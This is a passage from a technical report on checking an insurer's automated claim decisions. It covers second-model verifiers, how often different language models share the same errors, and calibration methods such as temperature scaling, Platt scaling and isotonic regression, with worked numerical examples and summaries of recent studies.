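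### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, define two signals for a verifier that reads the answer. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the first model's answer, and $p_v$ the verifier's probabilities. The cross-model perplexity is

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

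and the cross-model entropy is

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$ and $w$ runs over the verifier's whole vocabulary. The perplexity is high when the verifier gives low probabilities to the tokens that the first model wrote. The entropy is high when the verifier's probability is spread over many tokens at those positions.

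For a one-token answer, the perplexity is one divided by the verifier's probability for that answer, which is 1/0.20 = 5 for the burst-pipe claim. The entropy is 0.69 nats and would be the same if the first model had refused, because the verifier's distribution at the first token depends only on the prompt. Entropy is therefore a poor detector of open disagreement about coded decisions. If the verifier gave "refuse" 0.97 and "pay" 0.02, the perplexity of "pay" would rise to 50 while the entropy fell to about 0.15.

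For longer answers, the perplexity also depends on the verifier's tokeniser. Suppose two verifiers give "ask for documents" a total log-probability of −2.4. If one splits the phrase into three tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 2.23 and 1.82. A threshold set for one verifier therefore doesn't carry over to another.

Gorbett and Jana tested both signals on seven open models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They paired a first model with a verifier and used up to 2,000 questions from each of MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, running TriviaQA both with and without a text to consult. On MMLU, where the answer was a letter, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy, and scored higher in 12 of them.

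The table gives mean AUROCs for additional signals, using only pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the first model's by more than five percentage points.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
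| Verifier's probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Different final answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing final answers did at least as well as cross-model perplexity on every dataset, and far better on the mathematics problems of GSM8K (0.90 against 0.62). When a verifier reads the first model's solution instead of writing its own, it processes any faulty steps before it reaches the final number, and those steps can make a wrong number look likely. On TriviaQA without a text, the first model's own entropy beat both cross-model signals, so running the verifier would not have helped.

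Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct gave results close to chance on three of the four tests. This may be a weakness of small models, but it is a reason to test such a question before relying on it.

The averages also include many pairs that an insurer would not use. Gemma with 0.27 billion parameters got 24% of the MMLU questions right, about what guessing among four options would achieve. An insurer with a 90% accurate verifier and a model that solves 24% of the problems would do better to let the verifier decide the claims.

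Six of the MMLU pairs are a fairer test because they matched models of similar size (7 or 8 billion parameters) from different families. In two of them, the first model was OLMo. Its own entropy was no better than chance (0.50), while cross-model perplexity reached 0.82 and 0.90. In the other four, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.69 and the first model's own entropy averaged 0.70. The advantage among models of similar size therefore came entirely from the two OLMo pairs, although Gorbett and Jana conclude that coming from a different family is enough to make a model an effective verifier on such questions.

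Cross-model perplexity did worst, with an AUROC of 0.42, when Qwen 7B verified Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions that came with a text. The models' accuracies were 64% and 65%. The measure tended to rank right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones, while Mistral's own entropy reached an AUROC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge. However, Mistral's own perplexity on the same answers did even worse, at 0.30, which suggests that the wording of the answers was part of the problem. Answers given as one-letter codes would avoid the wording problem.

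The experiments included no frontier models, and the verifier was always at least as accurate as the first model. An insurer therefore can't use the results to predict what would happen if it checked a leading commercial model with a smaller one. For one-token codes, the results mainly support comparing the two models' decisions or using the verifier's probability for the first model's answer. These methods had nearly the same AUROC on MMLU, but the probability is more practical because the insurer can set a threshold on it.

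### Adding a second model to repeated sampling

A second model can also supplement the repeated runs that the insurer may already be making. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the answers of several models by meaning and compute two numbers:

- The first model's disagreement with itself is one minus the average similarity between its own answers.
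- The total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models.

Subtracting the first model's disagreement with itself from the total disagreement gives the part that asking the first model again can't reveal. With coded answers, the similarity is 1 for the same code and 0 for different codes. Suppose the other models pay and refuse a claim equally often. If the first model always pays, its disagreement with itself is 0 and the total is 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. If the first model also splits evenly, both numbers are 0.5 and the difference is 0.

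To keep the number of samples equal, they drew ten answers from one model for the first measure and two from each of five models for the second. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from five developers. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than repetition alone on all ten sets of tasks. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German, but only slightly on GSM8K. On short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so its mistakes affect these figures.

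The effect on the accuracy of the remaining answers was smaller. When the most doubtful 20% of HotpotQA answers were withheld, 69.2% of the rest were correct using total uncertainty and 66.2% using repetition alone. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, total uncertainty did slightly worse than repetition alone (73.0% against 75.0%).

The difference between the two numbers separated right from wrong answers best where the first model was most consistent. Even among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement between repeated runs, the difference was clearly larger for wrong answers. Earlier systems called a second model only when the first seemed unsure, which saves money but misses every error that the first model repeats confidently. The insurer would do better to run the verifier on all claims, or at least on a share of those that look safe.

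Disagreement was a poor signal of error on tasks with many valid answers, such as summaries, and on tasks where the models had different knowledge. In those cases, the other models often disagreed with correct answers. Fixed codes remove differences in wording, but a verifier with little knowledge of flood policies will still disagree with many correct decisions on floods.

### When the second opinion comes from a stronger model

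Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, study when to pass a case to a larger model, not to a person. The benefit of passing it on is the probability that the strong model is right minus the probability that the weak model's answer is right. Neither is known without labelled cases, so they substitute the strong model's own probabilities for the true ones. Write $s(y)$ for the probability that the strong model gives answer $y$, and $y_w$ for the weak model's answer. The benefit becomes

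$$\sum_y s(y)^2 - s(y_w) = \bigl[1 - s(y_w)\bigr] - \Bigl[1 - \sum_y s(y)^2\Bigr].$$

The first bracket is the chance that the strong model disagrees with the weak model's answer. The second is the chance that two runs of the strong model disagree with each other. If the strong model gives "pay" a probability of 0.05 and "refuse" 0.95, and the weak model chose "pay", the score is 0.95 − 0.095, or about 0.86. If the strong model is split evenly between the two, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because its answer would only be a guess.

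The subtraction makes sense when the strong model makes the final decision. When a person does, the insurer should leave it out, because a claim on which the strong model is evenly split is a good candidate for human review. The experiments show the difference between choosing cases for the strong model and choosing them for a person. When the system could pass up to 40% of cases to the strong model, selecting by disagreement beat selecting by the true probability that the weak model was wrong, because many of the cases the weak model got wrong were also too hard for the strong one.

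The method can also save money in daily use by running the strong model only on the cases passed to it. Noorani and colleagues ran both models many times on training cases, recorded how often their answers differed, and trained small predictors to estimate that disagreement from the prompt and the weak model's answer alone. On mathematics, database queries and programming, this did better than a predictor trained on whether the weak model's answers were correct. An insurer could train a similar predictor on old claims without knowing the right decisions. But the predictor would learn to predict when the models disagree, so it would also miss errors that both models make.

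### What shared errors cost

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of 1,000 claims, and a person reviews every claim on which they differ. In one case, the models' errors are independent, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer half the time. In the other, the second model repeats half of the first model's errors and is right on the other half.

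| Claims out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Half of the errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong, verifier right | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 50 |
| First model right, verifier wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Sent to a person | 185 | 100 |
| First model's errors caught | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Errors among decisions that take effect | 5 of 815 (0.6%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

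If the two models' errors are independent, disagreement catches 95% of the first model's errors and flags 18.5% of the claims. If the second model repeats half of the first model's errors, disagreement catches the other half and flags 10% of the claims. About half of the flagged decisions are wrong in both cases, so reviewers could not tell from their work that the second system misses ten times as many errors as the first.

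The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between the two models' errors, with each decision scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right. If both models have error rate $e$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the share of the first model's errors on which the verifier is also wrong is

$$e + \rho(1 - e).$$

For the second case, this gives $0.1 + 0.44 \times 0.9 = 0.5$, so repeating half the errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Recent measurements of leading models are near or above that figure.

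### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

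Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but on the Stanford data this raised agreement by only 2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. Models with different brand names can also be nearly identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

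Goel and colleagues correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of cases. Their measure compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

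The observed agreement is calculated for each case from the models' probabilities over the options, such as the 0.40 for the burst-pipe claim, and then averaged over all cases. A similarity score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

They also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after accounting for accuracy. The largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An insurer that used this judge to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate one.

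Kim, Goel and their colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three models were 91% to 93% accurate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). At 92% accuracy, the formula above implies that two of these models share about 60% of their errors, so a verifier from this group would dispute only about 40% of another member's errors.

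A weaker verifier can have more independent errors and still be a bad choice. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models, but the frontier models averaged 89% accuracy on these pairs and the open ones 66%. With those figures, an open verifier would dispute about 57% of a frontier model's errors and would flag about 35% of all decisions. Choosing 35% of the decisions at random would catch 35% of the errors.

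Other recent results agree that errors overlap, though they disagree about the role of the model family:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mix of benchmarks, and 0.40 against 0.38 on harder questions.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on estimation questions had a correlation of 0.59, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike.
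- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

These correlations come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. But a verifier clearly isn't independent just because it comes from another company.

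### Larger panels

If one verifier shares too many errors, the insurer might add more. The benefit shrinks quickly when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues express this as the number of independent models that would give an equally precise estimate of the average error rate, which for $n$ models with average error correlation $\bar\rho$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} .$$

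Their three frontier models come to 1.4, and ten judges built from five small open models come to about 3.5. Three matching answers from leading models are therefore weaker evidence than they look, though these figures don't predict how accurate a vote would be.

A panel of models that votes on the answer can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

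The insurer could instead use the panel only to flag disagreement, and review every case without a unanimous answer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so errors could go unreviewed on at most 1.6% of them. But 15 models, some of them weak, would rarely all agree, so the reviewers would probably have to see a large share of the cases.

Chen found that all 67 models in a panel were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). Even after careful adjustment, the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Pairwise figures can therefore make a panel look safer than it is, so the insurer should count directly how often all its models are wrong together. It should also count how often they then give the same answer, because those are the only errors that a rule flagging disagreement would miss.

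### Choosing and testing a verifier

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 old claims for which the correct decisions are known, and its model got 150 of them wrong. The insurer can run each candidate verifier on all 1,000 claims and record which of the model's decisions the verifier disputes.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Wrong decisions disputed (of 150) | Right decisions disputed (of 850) | Claims flagged |
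|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model from the same company | 88% | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Similar model from another company | 86% | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Small open model | 67% | 100 | 270 | 370 |

The most accurate candidate catches the fewest of the first model's errors because it makes most of the same ones. The small open model catches the most but flags more claims than the reviewers could check. If they can check 150 claims, the model from the other company is the best of the three. It also does slightly better than using the first model's own probability with a threshold of 0.70, which found 70 errors in 150 claims.

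*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* offers some support for choosing a second model whose errors overlap little with the first model's. Replacing a model's verdicts with those of a second stage raised accuracy by 10 points when their errors were least similar and by 3 points when they were most similar, though the comparison covered only six combinations. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also models the correlation between errors when selecting panel members, instead of ranking candidates by accuracy.

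The verifier should be judged mainly by how many errors it catches that the first model's own probabilities would have missed. In the invented data, 600 decisions had a probability of at least 0.90, and 30 of them were wrong. Suppose the verifier disputes 12 of those 30 and 18 of the 570 correct ones. Reviewing these 30 disputed decisions would catch 12 errors that no practical threshold on the first model's probability would have found. But because the sample has only 30 confident errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the verifier disputes runs from about 23% to 59%. The insurer should collect more confident errors before relying on the 40% figure.

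The insurer can remove the shared errors that come from the set-up rather than the models. It should check the policy text separately, since both models will follow whatever version they receive. It can list the options in a different order for the verifier, so that if both models favour the letter A, they disagree instead of falsely matching. The verifier should decide before it sees the first model's explanation, because a fluent argument for the wrong decision can make that decision look more probable.

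The count is valid only for the two models the insurer tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on models that write and test software, recommends measuring the error correlation again whenever a model is updated. The insurer can do this by keeping the labelled claims and rerunning them through both models after each update.

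## Turning scores into probabilities of error

The insurer only needs a signal that ranks claims to choose which ones to review, but it needs the probability that each decision is wrong to estimate how many wrong payments will get past the reviewers, or whether a check is worth its cost. It can't get this probability by subtracting the model's stated probability from 1, because a model may be right on only 70% of the claims where it states a probability of 0.90.

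Part of the reason, as noted earlier, is that training that rewards the best answer raises that answer's probability, and so does writing out a chain of reasoning before it. In a well-known early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the original text-predicting model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after the model was trained further as an assistant.

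### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The insurer can measure the mismatch using labelled claims. It groups the decisions into bands by stated probability and compares each band's average stated probability with the share of its decisions that were right. A reliability diagram plots each band as a point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share right on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

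Suppose the insurer tries a different model on its 1,000 old claims, and this one also gets 850 right.

| Stated probability | Claims | Average stated | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 50 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 100 | 0.78 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.90 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
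| 0.95 to 1 | 650 | 0.98 | 630 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each band:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average stated}_b - \text{share right}_b\,\bigr|$$

The last column adds up to 0.075. Very confident claims with a tiny gap carry most of the weight in that average, so only the diagram reveals the gap of 0.20 around 0.90, where the insurer might well put its review threshold.

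The ECE also depends on how the probabilities are divided into bands. Suppose the model gives 100 claims a probability of 0.60 and another 100 a probability of 0.80, and gets 70% right in both groups. If the groups are in separate bands, each band has a gap of 0.10. If they share one wide band, the average stated probability and the share right are both 0.70, so the gap disappears. Narrow bands can show gaps that are due only to chance, because they contain few claims. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten claims a probability of 0.90, the share it gets right will differ from 0.90 by 0.07 on average. Two published ECEs are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of bands and similar numbers of cases.

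### The Brier score

The ECE is zero even for the model in the earlier example that gives every claim 0.85 and is right on 85% of them. The Brier score also takes account of how well the probabilities separate right decisions from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_k$ and the outcome $y_k$, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong:

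$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$$

Lower is better. A right decision at 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81.

If we give each claim in the table its band's average probability, the model's Brier score is 0.111. The model that always gives 0.85 scores 0.128, which is worse, although its ECE is perfect. The score splits into three parts:

$$0.111 = 0.013 - 0.030 + 0.128$$

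The 0.013 comes from the gaps between stated and observed rates, and recalibration can remove it. The 0.030 measures how much the share of correct decisions varies between the bands, and more variation lowers the score. The 0.128 depends only on the overall accuracy. Recalibration can therefore lower the score to about 0.097 at best, and lowering it further would take a signal that better separates errors from correct decisions. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) likewise argues that calibrated probabilities give a reliable estimate of the average loss, but that calibration alone does not make a model useful for deciding about single cases.

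### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides all the logits by one number, the calibration temperature, before the softmax. AWS's *Temperature scaling*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, credits the method to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The formula is the same as for the sampling temperature, but here the insurer fits $T$ to labelled claims after the model has answered. It keeps the value with the lowest log loss,

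$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \ln p_T(y_k \mid x_k),$$

where $y_k$ is now the correct answer to claim $x_k$ and $p_T$ is the model's probability at temperature $T$. Confident errors add most to the log loss, because the logarithm grows without limit as the correct answer's probability approaches zero.

A model with two possible answers might assign its chosen answer a probability of 0.90 on every claim and be right on 70% of them. Its logit margin would always be 2.20.

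| Temperature | Stated probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.617 |
| 2.59 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.621 |

Log loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the fraction of decisions that are correct. Margins vary across real claims, so a single temperature has to be a compromise between them.

The insurer has to take the labels from claims it did not use to develop the prompt, and it needs further claims to test the result. Raw log-probabilities are enough for the fit if they cover every possible answer.

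In AWS's example, fewer than half of the predictions with raw probabilities between 70% and 80% were right. The average fitted temperature over several training runs was 2.62, and after scaling, 72% of the predictions in that band were right. Those predictions had started in higher bands, and scaling had moved the original ones to lower bands.

### What one temperature changes

Like the sampling temperature, the calibration temperature never changes which answer is most probable. It divides every claim's logit margin by the same number, so the ranking of claims by logit margin and the AUROC of that ranking stay the same.

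The ranking by maximum probability can change when there are more than two answers. Here one case has two possible answers and the other has six.

| | Logits 1 and 0 | One logit at 2.2 and five at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability at T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Maximum probability at T = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Logit margin at T = 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Logit margin at T = 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

At a temperature of 1, the six-answer case looks more doubtful because the five weaker answers together have a third of the probability. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the leading answer and each of the others, from 9 to 81, which leaves the other five with very little probability in total.

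Temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher maximum probability even when both have the same number of possible answers. With the insurer's three answers, logits of 1, 0 and −10 give a maximum probability of 0.73, and logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 give 0.69. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.88 and 0.91. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1, which can reverse pairs in the other direction. An insurer that reviews the 150 claims with the lowest maximum probability may therefore get a different 150 after temperature scaling, and it should check whether they contain more errors or fewer.

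### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling can't correct every kind of mismatch. With two answers, it always leaves 0.50 at 0.50, even if the model is right on only 30% of such cases. Platt scaling adds a second number. If $p$ is the stated probability, the corrected one is

$$q = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

The slope $b$ stretches or squeezes the probabilities, and the intercept $a$ moves them all up or down. With two answers, temperature scaling is the special case $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$. The insurer fits $a$ and $b$ by minimising the log loss on whether each answer was right or wrong. It can also replace the logarithm in the formula with another signal, such as the logit margin or the verifier's log-probability for the first model's answer.

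Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never gets a lower probability of being right. Suppose the model was right on 13 of 20 claims (65%) at a score of 0.70, but on only 11 of 20 (55%) at 0.80. These shares are in the wrong order, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 60%. It repeats this until no pair is out of order, which leaves a rising series of steps. The method can fit unusual shapes of correction, but with few labels it also fits chance differences between groups.

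| Method | What the insurer fits | Labels | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One divisor | The correct answer to each claim; relatively few claims | None by logit margin; possible changes by maximum probability |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept | Whether each decision was right; somewhat more claims | None if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | A series of steps | Whether each decision was right; many more claims | New ties, because all claims on a step get the same probability |

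If reviewers have time for only some of the claims on a step, the insurer can use the original score to choose among them.

### UCCI: error probabilities from token margins

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) applied isotonic regression to a system that passes difficult cases to a larger model, not to a person. The data were 75,000 labelled search queries from a photo management system. For each query, a model had to fill in up to six fields, such as camera, lens and focal length. The small model had 4 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion.

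The signal was one minus the average probability margin over the tokens of the small model's reply. Kotte used 22,500 queries to fit a map from this signal to the probability that at least one field was wrong, 15,000 to choose a threshold, and the other 37,500 to test the system. All the methods in the table had to reach an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values found. A cost of 1 is the cost of running the small model once.

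| Method | Cost per query |
|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 |
| Conformal prediction, on the uncalibrated margin | 2.18 |
| Threshold learned in the style of FrugalGPT, an earlier routing system | 2.24 |
| Threshold on the average token entropy | 2.31 |
| Large model for every query | 3.02 |

The cost of 2.08 is 31% lower than the cost of always using the large model. But for queries passed on to the large model, the formula leaves out the cost of first running the small one. A cost of 2.08 implies that the system passed on about 53% of queries. Including both runs for those queries raises the cost to about 2.61 and reduces the saving to about 13%.

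The results don't establish Kotte's conclusion that calibration is the part of the system worth engineering. Isotonic regression keeps the queries in the same order apart from ties, so a threshold on the raw margin could have selected almost exactly the same queries to pass on. The advantage over entropy must come mainly from using a different signal, and the smaller advantage over conformal prediction from choosing a different threshold.

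Isotonic regression reduced the reported ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, compared with 0.08 for temperature scaling. Kotte measured these figures on the same calibration set used to fit the map. Each step of an isotonic regression matches the observed error rate in the data it was fitted to, so its ECE there should be close to zero regardless of how well it works on new queries. The 0.03 is therefore hard to interpret, and an insurer should expect a larger calibration error on new cases. Kotte also proves an upper bound on the expected ECE that is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels.

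### One fit for different kinds of decision

A single map from scores to probabilities of error can be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose that half of the 200 claims in the band around 0.90 concern water damage and half concern theft, and that the model got 90 of the water damage claims right but only 50 of the theft claims. A single map would give all 200 claims a 30% chance of error, although the actual error rate was 10% for water damage and 50% for theft.

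In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) found such differences in Amazon product data. A small Qwen model, fine-tuned on about 9 million examples, filled in product attributes or abstained if no valid value applied. Its confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. They tested it on about 408,000 labelled examples and passed low-scoring cases to a much larger Qwen model.

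| Kind of field | Share of values wrong | AUROC | Share passed on at a common threshold of −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 19.0% | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| Category from a list | 15.5% | 0.74 | 27.8% |
| Number with a unit | 21.6% | 0.86 | 32.1% |
| Number without a unit | 19.7% | 0.86 | 22.8% |
| Free text | 21.5% | 0.72 | 48.3% |

The common threshold would send three times as many free-text values as yes-or-no values to a reviewer, although their error rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points. Mansoori and colleagues compared thresholds and did not fit calibration maps, but a single map would have the same weakness. It would greatly overestimate the number of errors in free text because the scores there are low.

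Confidence scores were less useful for separating right abstentions from wrong ones, because about 47% of the wrong ones scored above −0.1, close to the maximum of zero. The insurer's "ask for documents" is similar to an abstention and may need its own fit. With separate thresholds for each kind of field, and every abstention kept, the system passed on 19.3% of cases, compared with 26.4% with one threshold for all values. The share of final values that were right was nearly the same (81.5% against 81.7%). However, the larger model was less accurate on values than the small one, so these results can't show how much human review would have helped.

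Separate fits also need enough labels in every group. An insurer with 1,000 labelled claims can probably fit water damage and theft separately, but probably not the 60 groups formed by 20 types of claim with three possible answers each.

### Models sold with calibrated probabilities

Some companies now sell models that return a decision and its probability directly. One is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, software sends Jev a case with a typed question and gets back structured values instead of text. For a choice from a list, which is what the insurer would use, Jev returns the chosen option, a probability for each option and a confidence value. For a statement that is either true or false, it returns one number between 0 and 1.

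Almeida (2026), the company's founder, says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev's training optimises for calibrated decisions, and explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". A badly overconfident model could also meet this description, because it only requires that confidence rank decisions by accuracy.

Jev's launch post gives no calibration figures and uses the predictions of larger models as reference probabilities, as Islam (2026) notes in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*. Agreement with those models is weak evidence that an answer is right, because leading models share many errors. Islam, an engineer at Verne, ran her own small test in which Jev sorted messages from a public dataset into 77 categories. Its average confidence was 88.1% and its accuracy was 79.5%, with an ECE of 0.086. The 41% of answers with a confidence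 of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

One temperature fitted on 50 labels reduced the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it was 0.058, so the extra labels hardly helped a method that fits only one number. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0. These messages account for about three in ten of its errors, and temperature scaling can't raise that probability, because zero remains zero at any temperature. The zeros also make the log loss infinite, so they have to be replaced with a small positive number before fitting a temperature.

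A larger academic audit, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), found a different kind of error. It used Jev to answer yes-or-no questions about police reports of road crashes in Texas, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep, and compared Jev's probabilities with 2,416 human judgments of what the reports stated. The ECE was low, at 0.023, but the events were rare. Jev's probabilities averaged 4.8%, while only 2.7% of the answers were "yes", so adding up the probabilities would have overstated the number of events by about 80%.

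Rafe and Das estimated a slope of 1.63 and an intercept of −0.82. With these values, the Platt formula turns a stated 0.50 into 0.31 and a stated 0.90 into 0.94. A single temperature could not lower one and raise the other. They fitted corrections on half of the reports and tested them on the other half. Platt scaling and isotonic regression each reduced the ECE to 0.007. Eleven of the 16 questions had the 20 or more "yes" labels that Rafe and Das required for a separate fit, and Platt scaling improved calibration on ten of them. The correction required only about 3.4 hours of labelling from each of the three coders.

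In this audit, Jev gave probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never gave zero. For an event that occurs in one claim in 500, its average stated probability would therefore be at least five times too high. Recalibration could lower that average, but it couldn't rank the many claims that all got 0.01.

Rafe and Das also gave the reports to two frontier language models from different companies. Neither interface returned token probabilities, so they asked each model to write a probability with its answer. Only one of the models was calibrated without correction. The insurer therefore has to measure the calibration of its own model, even if that model is new or leading.

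### When a fit expires

A calibration fit applies to one model, with one prompt, on one mix of cases. Jev returns the same probabilities for the same input and prompt whoever sends them, but two companies can receive very different cases, so a model that is calibrated for one may not be calibrated for the other (Molas, 2026, *Jev can't be calibrated*).

The same thing can happen to one company over time. In the band around 0.90, water and theft claims were equally common and the model was right on 70% overall. If theft claims rise to three quarters of the band, the share right falls to

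$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.60,$$

although neither the model nor its scores have changed. Separate fits for water and theft would survive this change, but not a change in the kinds of theft that customers report.

A new model version can change both the error rate and the signal. When Mansoori and colleagues fine-tuned their small model, the share of wrong values fell from 31% to 21%, and the AUROC of the confidence score rose from 0.63 to 0.74. A map from scores to error probabilities fitted before the update would have overstated the errors after it. Providers can also change a model without much notice, so Rafe and Das recorded the version that the service returned with every call.

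Even a small change to the prompt can affect calibration. Moving the space before the answer code, as described earlier, improved the calibration of one model and worsened that of another. The insurer should therefore refit the conversion from scores to probabilities of error after any change to the model, the prompt, the list of answers or the way it extracts the probabilities.

The mix of claims can change without notice, so the insurer has to check for changes. It can draw 200 recent decisions at random, have a person check them, and compare the number of errors with the sum of the predicted error probabilities. If the sum is 20 and the probabilities are still accurate, the person will usually find between 12 and 28 errors. Finding 35 would be a good reason to refit. The sample has to include decisions that took effect without review, because ordinary review labels only the claims that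 looked doubtful, and a fit based on those alone would give only a guess at the error rate of the others.

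## Setting the review threshold from costs and reviewers' time

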